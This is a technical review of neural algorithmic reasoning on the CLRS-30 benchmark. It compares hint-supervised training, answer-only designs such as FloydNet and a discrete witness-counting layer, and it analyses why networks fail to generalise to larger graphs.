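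They also removed each item's position number for tasks where the answer doesn't depend on it. A sorted list is the same whatever order the numbers started in, so a network learning to sort doesn't need the positions. Depth-first search does need them, because it visits neighbours in numerical order.

Their other change is an extra loss based on inputs that an algorithm treats alike. Any algorithm that sorts by comparing numbers makes the same moves on [5, 2, 7] as on [40, 1, 90], because the numbers are in the same relative order. Many minimum-spanning-tree algorithms likewise make the same choices on two copies of a graph if the edges rank the same by length. For each training input, the researchers generated a second input of the same size with new numbers in the same relative order. The loss has nearly the same form as Hint-ReLIC's and trains the network to represent matching nodes alike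 and other nodes differently after every step.

But this method requires less knowledge of the algorithm. For Hint-ReLIC, someone has to work out what the algorithm ignores at each step. This method only requires knowing that the algorithm depends on nothing but the order of the numbers, which is true of every comparison sort. Relying on order also limits the method to a few problems. Shortest paths depend on sums of edge lengths, so changing the lengths can change the paths even when the edges stay in the same order from shortest to longest.

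### Where answers alone beat hints

The table shows scores on inputs of 64 items after training on at most 16. The first row covers the same 17 algorithms as the Hint-ReLIC comparison, and the last entry in that row includes the extra loss only where it applies.

| | Conventional hints | Hint-ReLIC | New design, no hints | With extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 algorithms | 78.9 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
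| Insertion sort | 75.28 | 92.70 | 90.67 | 98.74 |
| Heapsort | 32.12 | 95.16 | 90.67 | 98.74 |
| Minimum | 97.78 | 99.37 | 99.98 | 99.99 |
| Binary search | 74.60 | 89.68 | 85.29 | 87.12 |
| Prim | 87.64 | 87.97 | 85.70 | 85.20 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 46.51 | 72.23 | 42.16 | – |

Even without the extra loss, the new design beat conventional hints on 14 of the 18 algorithms that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested. Hint-ReLIC still beat their best version on 10 of the 17 algorithms with scores in both papers.

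Sorting was the clearest success. A network trained only on sorted lists has no sorting algorithm to imitate, so one network provides the scores for all four sorting algorithms. Four of the seven wins over Hint-ReLIC are therefore the same result. The extra loss raised the sorting score by eight points, but the standard error without it was also about eight points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Results were much more consistent across training runs with the extra loss.

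### A vector for every pair of nodes

In 2023 the best use of hints was still ahead overall. In 2026, *FloydNet* changed this with a design that stores a vector $R_{ik}$ for every ordered pair of nodes, instead of mainly for single nodes. To update the pair $(i, k)$, it considers every node $j$ as a midpoint, as the Floyd-Warshall algorithm does, and combines what it has stored about the two halves of the route:

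$$o_{ik} = \sum_j \alpha_{ijk}\,\big(W_L R_{ij} + W_R R_{jk}\big)$$

The weights $\alpha_{ijk}$ come from softmax attention over the midpoints, and training learns the matrices $W_L$ and $W_R$.

*FloydNet* reports an average of 96.64% on CLRS-30, but ten of the thirty scores come from networks trained with hints. The networks trained without hints average 94.81%, still well above the 82.89% of G-ForgetNet, which uses hints throughout.

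Hints raised the score on depth-first search from 75.10% to 100%. They also added between 6 and 10 points on four dynamic-programming algorithms, which solve a problem using a table of answers to smaller problems. But they lowered binary search from 94.47% to 24.70% and Floyd-Warshall from 96.20% to 64.20%. The networks being compared also differed in depth. Hints take up so much memory that the networks trained with them had 8 layers, compared with 32 to 80 for the others, and training with hints still ran out of memory on nine of the algorithms.

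On random graphs of 160 nodes, hints lowered accuracy even for depth-first search, from 60.6% to 26.4%. For minimum spanning trees, accuracy was 97.6% without hints and 38.9% with them. A perfect score at 64 nodes therefore did not guarantee high accuracy at 160.

The amount of training data also mattered. The same design averaged 90.13% when trained on a fixed set instead of an unlimited supply of new inputs. On the Knuth–Morris–Pratt string-matching algorithm, the new inputs raised the score from 27.37% to 99.43%.

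### Counting witnesses

Mohsenvand measured three ways in which soft attention fails as inputs grow, and in November 2026 designed a layer to avoid all three. Like *FloydNet*, the layer stores a vector for every pair of items and updates it through a third item. It tests each third item and counts those that pass, instead of averaging over them all.

For a pair $(i, j)$, every item $k$ is a candidate witness, meaning a possible piece of evidence about how $i$ and $j$ are related. One learned yes-or-no test, $A$, looks at the pair $(i, k)$, and another, $B$, looks at $(k, j)$. The count of witnesses that pass both is

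$$N(i,j) = \sum_k A(i,k)\,B(k,j)$$

For example, five towns are joined by one-way roads, P → Q → R → S → T, and the network must decide whether a driver can get from P to T. We assume that both tests have learned to check whether the network has already recorded a route between two towns. At the start, it has recorded only the four roads. The table shows the results of both tests on each possible midpoint for the pair (P, T).

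| Midpoint | Loop 1: route from P? | Loop 1: route to T? | Loop 2: route from P? | Loop 2: route to T? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| R | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| S | No | Yes | No | Yes |

No midpoint passes both tests in loop 1, so the count for (P, T) is 0. In the same loop, Q is a witness for a route from P to R, and S is a witness for a route from R to T, so R passes both tests in loop 2 and the count rises to 1. Each loop can double the length of the routes found, so $L$ loops can find routes up to $2^L$ roads long, whereas breadth-first search advances one road per step.

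Each test gives exactly 0 or 1, so irrelevant towns add nothing to the count. If each of them scored 0.01 instead, a thousand would add 10, far more than the 1 added by a real witness.

A larger map can also produce counts larger than any in training, so the layer doesn't pass the counts on. It compares two counts at a time and outputs two bits, which show whether the first is larger and whether they are equal. If the second count comes from tests that never pass, it is always 0, so the first bit shows whether there is at least one witness.

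Counting also has a connection to softmax. Suppose three witnesses have scores of 5, 5 and 3. The sum at the bottom of the softmax is then

$$2e^{5/T} + e^{3/T}$$

As the temperature $T$ falls towards zero, the second term becomes negligible compared with the first, leaving the best score, 5, and the number of witnesses that share it, 2. Mohsenvand calls the fully discrete version of the layer the "cold block" because it works directly with these two quantities.

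A yes-or-no test provides no useful gradient for training, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the result the same. Training therefore uses the exact test to compute the layer's output, but uses the slope of a smooth curve to adjust the weights. The loss measures error only in the final answer.

### Maximum retrieval with 16,384 items

In maximum retrieval, the witnesses against an item are the items with higher priority, so the correct item is the one with no witnesses. Mohsenvand trained a network of this kind on sets of 5 to 16 items. In all ten training runs, it chose correctly on at least 99.95% of sets at every size tested, up to 16,384 items. It erred only on sets whose two highest priorities were equal after rounding. The best earlier method scored 62.7% at 4,096 items.

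The design leaves little for this network to learn. Ordinary code compares the priorities exactly, and the learned test receives only the outcome and the classes of the two items. With ten classes, the test has 200 possible inputs, and once it is right on all of them, the size of the set no longer matters. The result is strong evidence that exact comparisons and counts prevent the failures of soft attention, but the network didn't have to learn how to compare numbers.

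### Two versions on thirty algorithms

Most of the headline scores on CLRS-30 come from a less strict version, the general block. It converts the input's numbers into learned vectors and carries real-valued vectors from loop to loop. Half of its 128 channels count witnesses and output bits, while the other half output a real number for the strength of the best witness. It has about 147,000 parameters, compared with 73 million in a 32-layer *FloydNet*.

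The cold block receives numbers only through exact comparisons. In every loop, it rebuilds its vectors from the original input and the bits found so far, so real-valued errors cannot accumulate in them.

| Network | Hints | CLRS-30 average |
|---|---|---|
| *FloydNet*, as published | For 10 algorithms | 96.64% |
| *FloydNet*, without hints | None | 94.81% |
| General block, one per algorithm | None | 97.04% |
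| General block, one for all thirty | None | 97.20% |
| General or cold block, chosen by algorithm | None | 97.98% |

The separate general blocks beat the hint-free *FloydNet* on 13 algorithms, tied on 7 and lost on 10. Their average was only 0.4 points above *FloydNet*'s published average, and they did much worse on depth-first search, scoring 72.97% against *FloydNet*'s 100%.

The shared block averaged 97.20% after Mohsenvand made two adjustments for particular algorithms, dividing task-scheduling deadlines by the input size and running depth-first search for one loop per node. Before these changes, it averaged 96.87%. Earlier versions had also been evaluated on the official test, which could have influenced the final design, but the shared block still averaged 97.06% on newly generated test inputs.

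The 97.98% is a less reliable measure of the method because Mohsenvand made some of the choices behind it after seeing results. The choices registered in advance gave 94.77%.

The cold block did best on algorithms where numbers affect the answer only through comparisons. It was right on every test input for 9 of these 12 algorithms, including all four sorts and depth-first search, but not for strongly connected components.

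### What the designer supplies

The general block has less built in than the cold block. It uses the same configuration for all thirty algorithms. Its main addition is an extra input on five graph algorithms with edge lengths, which gives each length relative to a typical short edge in the same graph.

| Algorithms | What the cold block has built in |
|---|---|
| Sorting, minimum, binary search, activity selection | Exact comparisons of positions and of values in the same units |
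| Quickselect | The same comparisons, eight extra training sizes and a loss that starts at an earlier loop |
| Task scheduling | Exact comparisons, deadlines divided by input size and unaltered positions |
| Depth-first search, topological sort, strongly connected components | Exact comparisons of positions and one loop per node |
| Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra, shortest paths in acyclic graphs, Floyd-Warshall | A fixed rule for adding up the lengths of routes |
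| Kruskal | A fixed rule for the longest edge on a route |
| Prim | The same longest-edge rule and a count of edges along the tree |

For the remaining algorithms, Mohsenvand used only the general block. The fixed rule for route lengths is

$$R(u,v) \leftarrow \min\Big(R(u,v),\ \min_k\big(R(u,k) + W(k,v)\big)\Big)$$

where $W$ holds the edge lengths and $R$ the best routes so far. This is the Bellman-Ford update, carried out from every starting node at once. The block learns only which midpoints $k$ to allow and how to turn the resulting comparisons into an answer. Mohsenvand therefore treats the near-perfect scores on the six shortest-path and spanning-tree algorithms as a ceiling and leaves them out of the 97.98%.

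Another experiment tested how much storing a vector for every pair helps. When the network stored one vector per item instead, with the same exact tests, its score stayed within half a point on 12 algorithms, including sorting and breadth-first search. On the other 18, the average fell from 97.40% to 61.31%. Mohsenvand ran this experiment only once, but a 36-point drop is too large to attribute to an unlucky run.

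Hints specify what a network should have computed by each step. With the cold block, the designer instead specifies the available operations, such as comparing two numbers or linking two items through a third. Both approaches require knowledge of the problem, but the same operations can serve many algorithms, while each algorithm needs its own hints.

### What the design guarantees

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used a loss to encourage a network to treat [5, 2, 7] and [40, 1, 90] alike, since their numbers are in the same order. The cold block's design guarantees this. If numbers enter only through comparisons, replacing them with others in the same order leaves every bit unchanged, so the answer is unchanged too. Mohsenvand proved this and a similar result for shortest paths, and checked it on 41 trained models. None of their 5.3 million answers changed. In the same test, as many as 636 of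 the general block's 2,048 answers on Bellman-Ford changed.

A network can give the same answer to equivalent inputs and still be wrong, so proving it correct takes a separate argument. Mohsenvand found such an argument for cold blocks that answer questions such as "is X an ancestor of Y?" from a list of statements about who is whose parent. A language model reads the statements, and the block keeps three bits for each pair of mentions of people. The block trained on yes-or-no answers, with at most 16 statements at a time.

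With so few bits, the trained block amounts to a finite table, and two checks are enough.

1. The first check shows that the block never wrongly answers yes. If Y is not a descendant of X, everyone in the statements is either X or a descendant of X, or belongs to the rest. One small example contains every way in which these two groups can appear in a statement. If the block answers no on that example, it answers no in every such case.
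2. The second check shows that it finds every true chain of descent. If the two halves of a chain each have certain bits, the whole chain gets them one loop later. The block can therefore join longer and longer chains, and the number of loops needed grows only with the logarithm of the length.

Of 28 training runs, the 23 that learned the task passed both checks, and the checks rejected the other five. The 23 runs are therefore correct for any number of statements, provided the statements contain no cycles and the language model reads them correctly. This proof doesn't extend to the blocks trained on CLRS-30.

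In 2-SAT, each condition requires at least one of two yes-or-no statements to be true, and the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold together. After training on at most 16 variables, three cold blocks made only one error in total on test problems with 500 variables. But the design limits what the layer can learn. Mohsenvand proved that, without position numbers, no network of this kind can solve equations about whether the sum of three variables is odd or even, however it is trained.

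### The cost of looking at every triple

Each loop tests every possible third item for every pair, so the work grows with the cube of the input size. Going from 64 to 1,600 nodes multiplies the work by more than 15,000. The work in *FloydNet* grows at the same rate, although its optimised code avoids storing all the triples in memory at once.

A GNN that sends messages only along real edges needs far less computation on a sparse graph. The discrete executors that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained with hints ran on graphs of 1,600 nodes, whereas the largest graphs in Mohsenvand's tests of CLRS algorithms had 256. Tests of maximum retrieval could use up to 16,384 items because the task only compares items two at a time.

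### What hints still offer

Training a network only on answers can't determine which algorithm it uses. Someone who wants it to run insertion sort specifically needs to supervise the algorithm's steps or build them into the network's design.

Hints also give each state a known meaning, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check their discrete executors directly against the algorithm. Networks trained only on answers can be checked too, as the ancestor proofs show, but the bits in those networks had no predefined meaning. Mohsenvand had to extend the argument three times after finding trained blocks that it didn't cover.

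Hints can also make training easier. Discrete executors learned breadth-first search perfectly with hints but found only 79% of the correct pointers on 64-node graphs without them. The cold block shows that some discrete networks can learn from answers alone, but it differs from those executors in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

Some algorithms depend on intermediate quantities that networks don't seem to learn from answers alone. One such algorithm finds the binary search tree with the lowest expected search cost, using a formula that combines the costs of smaller trees. The general block scored 82.71% on it, while versions with the formula built in were exact. Conventional hints weren't enough either, since *FloydNet* scored 82.87% with them. Mohsenvand didn't train any of the new blocks with hints, so we don't know whether the two approaches would work better together.

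## Where does the extrapolation break down?

As inputs grow, soft attention can spread its weight over too many nodes, confuse close scores and pass errors from one step to the next. Networks also fail on larger inputs for reasons that have little to do with attention. More nodes create more chances for a mistake, the inputs may look different from those used in training, and some algorithms need far more steps. Training targets for steps or attention help with some of these problems but do little for others.

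### A low error rate on a large graph

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report scores for a Pointer Graph Network, one of the SALSA-CLRS baselines. In breadth-first search on 1,600-node graphs, it found the right parent for 98.5% of the nodes, but it never got every node in a graph right.

If each node is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a graph of $n$ nodes is entirely right with probability $p^n$. For these graphs that is

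$$0.985^{1600} \approx 3 \times 10^{-11}$$

or about three graphs in 100 billion. To get half the graphs right, the network would need an error rate of

$$1 - 0.5^{1/1600} \approx 0.00043$$

which is about 0.04% per node, roughly 35 times lower than its actual rate. The error rate that allows half the graphs to be right is close to $0.69/n$, so it halves whenever the number of nodes doubles. A network with a constant error rate will eventually get nearly every graph wrong, however low that rate is.

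| Nodes | Nodes right (%) | Whole graphs right (%) | Whole graphs right if errors were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 99.8 | 88.1 | 85 |
| 160 | 99.6 | 66.3 | 53 |
| 800 | 98.7 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| 1,600 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.000000003 |

The real scores are a little higher than the calculation predicts, which means the errors cluster. They cluster much more for maximal independent sets, where the same baseline labelled 98.9% of nodes correctly at 1,600 nodes and got 5.2% of whole graphs right. If the errors were independent, it would have got about two graphs in 100 million right. The scores are averages over five training runs, so one good run could account for most of that 5.2%.

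On depth-first search and Prim's algorithm, the learned rule itself stops working at moderate sizes, unlike on breadth-first search, where a nearly correct rule fails because it runs on too many nodes. The baseline's node-level accuracy on depth-first search fell from 82.0% at 16 nodes to 38.4% at 80 and 23.1% at 1,600. On Prim's algorithm, it fell from 96.4% to 79.7% and then 66.8% at the same sizes. Neither network got a whole graph right, even at 80 nodes.

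A single change can also affect far more of the answer in depth-first search. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of a ring of nodes. The search starts at node 1, moves to node 2 and continues round the ring, so each node's parent is the one before it. Removing the edge between nodes 1 and 2 forces the search to go the other way, which reverses every parent pointer.

Training a network to predict an algorithm's intermediate steps, called hints, doesn't always lower its error rate. Minder and colleagues trained a recurrent GNN on shortest paths with and without hints. On random graphs of 16 nodes, it found 97.6% of predecessors with hints and 98.9% without them. At 1,600 nodes, it found 15.8% with hints and 74.3% without. But their networks use hint predictions only to compute the training loss, and don't feed them into the next step. The comparison is therefore evidence against using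 hints as an extra loss, but provides little evidence about networks that feed their hint predictions into later steps.

Discrete executors do use them that way and made no errors on this benchmark, but only when their discrete states were in place. Attention targets could also reduce wrong choices, but the error rate would have to keep falling as the graphs grew.

### Inputs that look different at larger sizes

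Even a correct rule for small inputs can fail if the numbers that describe the input change with its size. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, found this problem in the original CLRS-30. Every node comes with a position number, which some algorithms use to break ties. In a graph of $n$ nodes, node $i$ has position

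$$\frac{i-1}{n}$$

Neighbouring positions are 0.0625 apart in a 16-node graph and about 0.016 apart in a 64-node graph. If all the training graphs have 16 nodes, the gap is always 0.0625, and a network can learn to rely on it.

To separate this effect from size, Mahdavi and colleagues took a network that ran depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs. They then gave it the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, with their original positions. The input was the same size as before, but the positions ran from 0 to 0.25 instead of from 0 to nearly 1, and the network failed.

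One remedy was to draw random positions between 0 and 1 during training and sort them, so that the order stayed the same but the gaps varied. This slowed training, so only half the graphs used random positions. On seven algorithms that depend on order, the average score at 64 nodes rose from 60.47% to 66.18%. The score for finding the maximum subarray rose from 26.60% to 47.85%, but depth-first search reached only 31.71%, up from 25.36%, and string matching didn't improve.

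The next table shows the average over the benchmark's 24 distinct tasks as Mahdavi and colleagues added one change after another. They trained all these networks on final answers alone.

| Training setup | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Original setup, 1,000 training inputs | 60.93 |
| 100,000 training inputs | 69.23 |
| Random positions as well | 71.11 |
| A processor combining message passing with attention between edges | 74.33 |

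More training data helped most, which suggests that some of the apparent failure to extrapolate was ordinary overfitting to 1,000 examples. Random positions have since become so standard that Mohsenvand lists a network trained without them as an exception.

Other inputs can shift in the same way. In the benchmark's task-scheduling problem, deadlines grow with the number of tasks. When Mohsenvand divided the deadlines by the input size, the score of the network trained on all thirty algorithms rose from 91.85% to 99.07%.

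Hints and attention targets do not correct such a shift, because the network still has to compute each step from the unfamiliar numbers. Mahdavi and colleagues tested three older processors with and without hints, and hints lowered the average score of all three. The score of a fully connected message-passing network fell from 60.04% to 51.02%. Changing how numbers enter the network addresses the cause more directly. Mohsenvand's discrete network for depth-first search was right on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes when it compared positions exactly. A version that received encoded positions was right on every 64-node graph but not on every 128-node graph.

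### When validation scores stop being useful

Researchers normally choose between networks using validation data, which they hold back from training. In CLRS-30 the validation inputs are no larger than the training inputs, so many networks score nearly perfectly and the choice between them is almost arbitrary.

Mahdavi and colleagues trained several architectures to find articulation points, the nodes whose removal splits a graph. All scored 100% on validation graphs, but between 69% and 88% on larger ones. Three networks with the same architecture, trained to find the cheapest order for multiplying matrices, all scored about 99.5% on validation inputs. On larger inputs, some scored about 60% and others about 80%.

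Relying on validation scores can also mean stopping training too early. One network learned to find bridges, the edges whose removal splits a graph. After its validation score was almost perfect, further training raised its accuracy on larger graphs from around 30% to above 90%.

A high score on the larger test graphs can be misleading too. Mahdavi and colleagues' best network scored 98.69% on bridges, but most bridges in those graphs lie on chains that branch off a large connected part. The researchers therefore built 1,000 pairs of graphs, each graph containing two random communities. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joins the communities, so it is a bridge. In the other, a second edge joins them, so the first is no longer a bridge.

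The network classified that edge correctly in both graphs for only seven pairs (0.7%). Guessing would get 25% of pairs right, and always giving the edge the same label would get none, so the score suggests that the second connection hardly affected the network's output. The network had probably learned to recognise dangling chains, which was enough for the official test.

Hints provide more values to check during validation and could expose a network that takes a shortcut. But they come from the same small inputs, and Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found that networks can match every hint on small graphs and still fail on deeper ones.

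### Density and graph families

Nodes in the larger CLRS-30 graphs also have more neighbours. Most of the benchmark's random graphs include each possible edge with probability 0.5, so a node has 7.5 neighbours on average in a 16-node graph and 31.5 in a 64-node graph. Some of the apparent failure to generalise to larger graphs may therefore come from the increase in neighbours per node rather than the increase in nodes.

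Mahdavi and colleagues separated the effect of the number of nodes from the effect of the number of neighbours by using graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours. One test doubled the nodes from 16 in training to 32 in testing and kept four neighbours per node. Another kept 32 nodes throughout but doubled the neighbours per node from four to eight. The table gives the percentage of nodes predicted correctly, with the percentage of graphs predicted entirely correctly in brackets.

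| Algorithm | More nodes | More neighbours | More of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.92 (97.77) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Depth-first search | 81.76 (3.67) | 98.91 (81.57) | 74.63 (0.13) |
| Prim | 95.33 (53.20) | 85.72 (4.47) | 87.02 (6.67) |
| Floyd-Warshall | 64.51 (0) | 51.98 (0) | 63.84 (0) |

Performance dropped mainly because of the extra nodes for depth-first search and the extra neighbours for Prim's algorithm. A node with more neighbours has more candidate edges to compare, so better attention could plausibly help with the extra neighbours. The experiment doesn't test this, because its networks had no attention targets.

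Graphs of the same size can also differ in how far apart their nodes are. Minder and colleagues trained a Pointer Graph Network without hints on small Erdős–Rényi graphs, then tested it on three families of graphs. A Watts–Strogatz graph is a ring in which each node connects to its nearest neighbours, except for a few edges that have been moved to random nodes. The scores are for graphs with 1,600 nodes.

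| Algorithm | Erdős–Rényi | Watts–Strogatz | Delaunay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.9% | 80.6% | 40.3% |
| Dijkstra | 92.2% | 72.5% | 51.0% |
| Prim | 71.9% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| Depth-first search | 25.8% | 21.3% | 35.4% |

At 16 nodes, the breadth-first-search scores were 100% on all three families. The gap between families on larger graphs is consistent with the number of steps a search needs, which is small in a large random graph but much higher in a Delaunay graph, where each edge covers only a short distance. Prim's algorithm adds one node at a time in every family, and its scores vary much less. Testing only on Erdős–Rényi graphs would have suggested that breadth-first search was almost solved.

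In *Beyond Erdos-Renyi*, Georgiev, Lió and colleagues (2023) tested a leading model on other graph families and similarly found it hard to generalise to every family at once. For a single target family, it helped to use a measure of distance between graphs to choose training graphs that resemble it.

Using hints only as an extra loss term didn't close the gap between graph families. The recurrent GNN that Minder and colleagues trained on breadth-first search correctly identified 62.2% of parents on the largest Delaunay graphs without hints and 33.6% with them, although the scores without hints varied widely between runs.

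### Cases that small graphs rarely contain

Some training sets can't determine which algorithm the network should learn. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that breadth-first and depth-first search produce the same parent assignments on a tree. Hints can help distinguish the two searches, because they reach the nodes in different orders, but hints can't help with a situation that no training graph contains.

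Mohsenvand found such a gap in the task of identifying strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another. For each node, the network must point to the node that represents its component. Most of the wrong answers were in the right component but at the wrong entry point, meaning a node that an edge from another component leads to. Components with several entry points are rare in small random graphs, so the network had little chance to learn which one to choose.

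Mohsenvand first designed training graphs with many such components, which required knowing what cases the training set lacked. A second method finds the missing cases by changing small training graphs one edge at a time, running several saved networks on each version, and adding the graphs on which they disagree to the training set. In one 16-node example, two networks gave the right representative for three nodes, while a third network chose another entry point of the same component.

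| Training graphs | Score at 64 nodes | Components with five or more entry points entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.02% | 56% |
| Standard plus disagreements | 97.12% | 88% |
| Designed by hand | 98.21% | 92% |

The added graphs were no larger than the old ones, so better coverage of small cases improved accuracy on graphs four times the size. The gain shrank on even larger graphs. The network scored 89.0% at 96 nodes and 80.0% at 128 with the added disagreements, compared with 95.0% and 87.4% with the hand-designed set.

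The method can find an error only if it occurs on small graphs and the networks don't all make the same mistake. Mohsenvand stopped after one round because the errors that remained at 64 nodes almost never appeared among the disagreements on 16-node graphs.

Harder training graphs aren't always better, either. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that decides which nodes are connected. The paper proves that $L$ layers can do this correctly for graphs with a diameter (the largest distance between two connected nodes) of up to $3^L$, so two layers are enough for a diameter of 9. Training graphs within this limit push the network towards the algorithm, while those beyond it push it towards a heuristic based on how many neighbours each node has. Which one it learns depends on whether most of the training graphs are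 within the limit.

### Addition and the size of numbers

A network that has to calculate with numbers may not learn even addition exactly. Klindt (2023), in *Controlling Neural Network Smoothness for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained two-layer networks to add two real numbers. Exact solutions are within their reach. For instance, if $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, then

$$x + y = \sigma(x + y) - \sigma(-x - y)$$

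so two hidden units of this kind are enough. The trained networks didn't find an exact solution. They made errors even within the region covered by the training data, larger ones in gaps between training regions, and the largest outside the whole range. Making the networks wider produced more complicated patterns of error.

A shortest path on a larger graph can require more additions and larger totals, so the network can repeat its errors more often and encounter numbers outside the training range. Hints give the correct total after each step, but training on those totals is the same approach that failed to produce exact addition in Klindt's experiments. Attention targets only help the network choose which numbers to add. This is why Rodionov and Prokhorenkova left the addition to ordinary code and trained their network only to decide when to use it.

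Exact learning is possible for binary numbers under special conditions. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that a large enough group of infinitely wide networks can, with high probability, learn binary addition and multiplication without error. The training examples isolate the rules for individual bits, which is a very detailed form of step supervision. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with problem size.

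These networks have a fixed input length. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues explain that a graph algorithm would need the whole graph in one input of $B$ bits, which limits the graph to at most about $B$ nodes. Their GNN version stores only local information at each node, so the number of bits limits graph size only for algorithms that number every node. For those algorithms, one extra bit roughly doubles the maximum graph size. If a graph has more nodes than the bits can number, some nodes must share a number, and the network can't use it to tell them apart. Training on steps or attention can't remove this limit because it comes from the input format.

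Networks fail in a similar way when they lack an operation the algorithm needs. String matching requires counting how many characters have matched so far, but Mohsenvand's discrete layer passes on comparisons instead of counts. When the count was built in as a fixed program, the networks for both string-matching algorithms were exact in all six training runs.

### Algorithms that need many steps in sequence

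Depth-first search remains difficult even for a network that makes no numerical errors, because each move depends on which nodes the search has already visited. A network that doubles its reach in every loop can find a route of 1,600 edges in 11 loops, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for computing the order in which depth-first search visits nodes.

There is theoretical evidence that no such shortcut exists. Finding this order is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem solvable in polynomial time. "Fast" means that the number of parallel steps grows no faster than some power of $\log n$. Problems with such methods form the class NC. Most computer scientists doubt that NC includes every polynomial-time problem, but no one has proved that it doesn't.

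Each loop of Mohsenvand's network is a fast parallel computation. If the network could find the depth-first order of every graph in a number of loops that grew only as a power of $\log n$, the whole run would also be a fast parallel computation. The number of loops must therefore grow faster than that, unless NC contains all polynomial-time problems. The same reasoning applies to ordinary message passing, whose steps are also easy to run in parallel. The result concerns the hardest graphs and doesn't prove that every graph needs one loop per node.

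More loops give a network time to finish, but they don't guarantee a correct answer. Mohsenvand's general network scored 73.03% on depth-first search after 8 loops and 79.62% after one loop per node, with separate training runs ranging from 71.44% to 91.02%.

Hints can help a network learn what to do in each step of a sequential algorithm, as they did for *FloydNet* on depth-first search, and attention targets can help it choose the next node. Neither reduces the number of steps the algorithm needs, so a network with too few loops will still fail.

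### Who decides when to stop?

The official tests don't always require much depth. In CLRS-30's Bellman-Ford test, the longest correct path in each graph has only 4 to 7 edges, and Mohsenvand allowed 13 loops for these inputs. A network that can't reach beyond a fixed distance can therefore score as well as one that can follow longer paths. On graphs of 256 nodes with paths of up to 244 edges, the general network's score fell to 77.3%, while a version with discrete parts designed to double their reach scored 98.2%. Each result comes from a single training run.

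The number of loops during training also affects which rule a network learns. On 2-SAT, a network trained with more loops than it needed learned to find contradictions only up to about 24 to 31 steps long. With a tighter limit on loops, it learned to double its reach with each loop, so it needed about one more loop each time the longest contradiction doubled in length.

At test time, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova followed earlier studies in telling the network how many steps the real algorithm takes and running it for that many. For breadth-first search, this number reveals roughly how far away the farthest node is. Supplying it also prevents the network from losing a correct answer by running too long, so the reported score measures how well the network carries out the steps, but not whether it can decide when to stop.

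In Mohsenvand's shortest-path test on a map of 250 towns, the general networks lost correct answers as they kept running, so their scores depended heavily on when the researcher stopped them. The discrete networks stopped changing after 71 or 72 loops, with every answer correct, so they didn't need a preset number of loops.

Step supervision can include a target for when to stop, as it did in the 2019 executor. Testing whether the network stops at the right step on larger inputs requires letting it use its own stopping rule.
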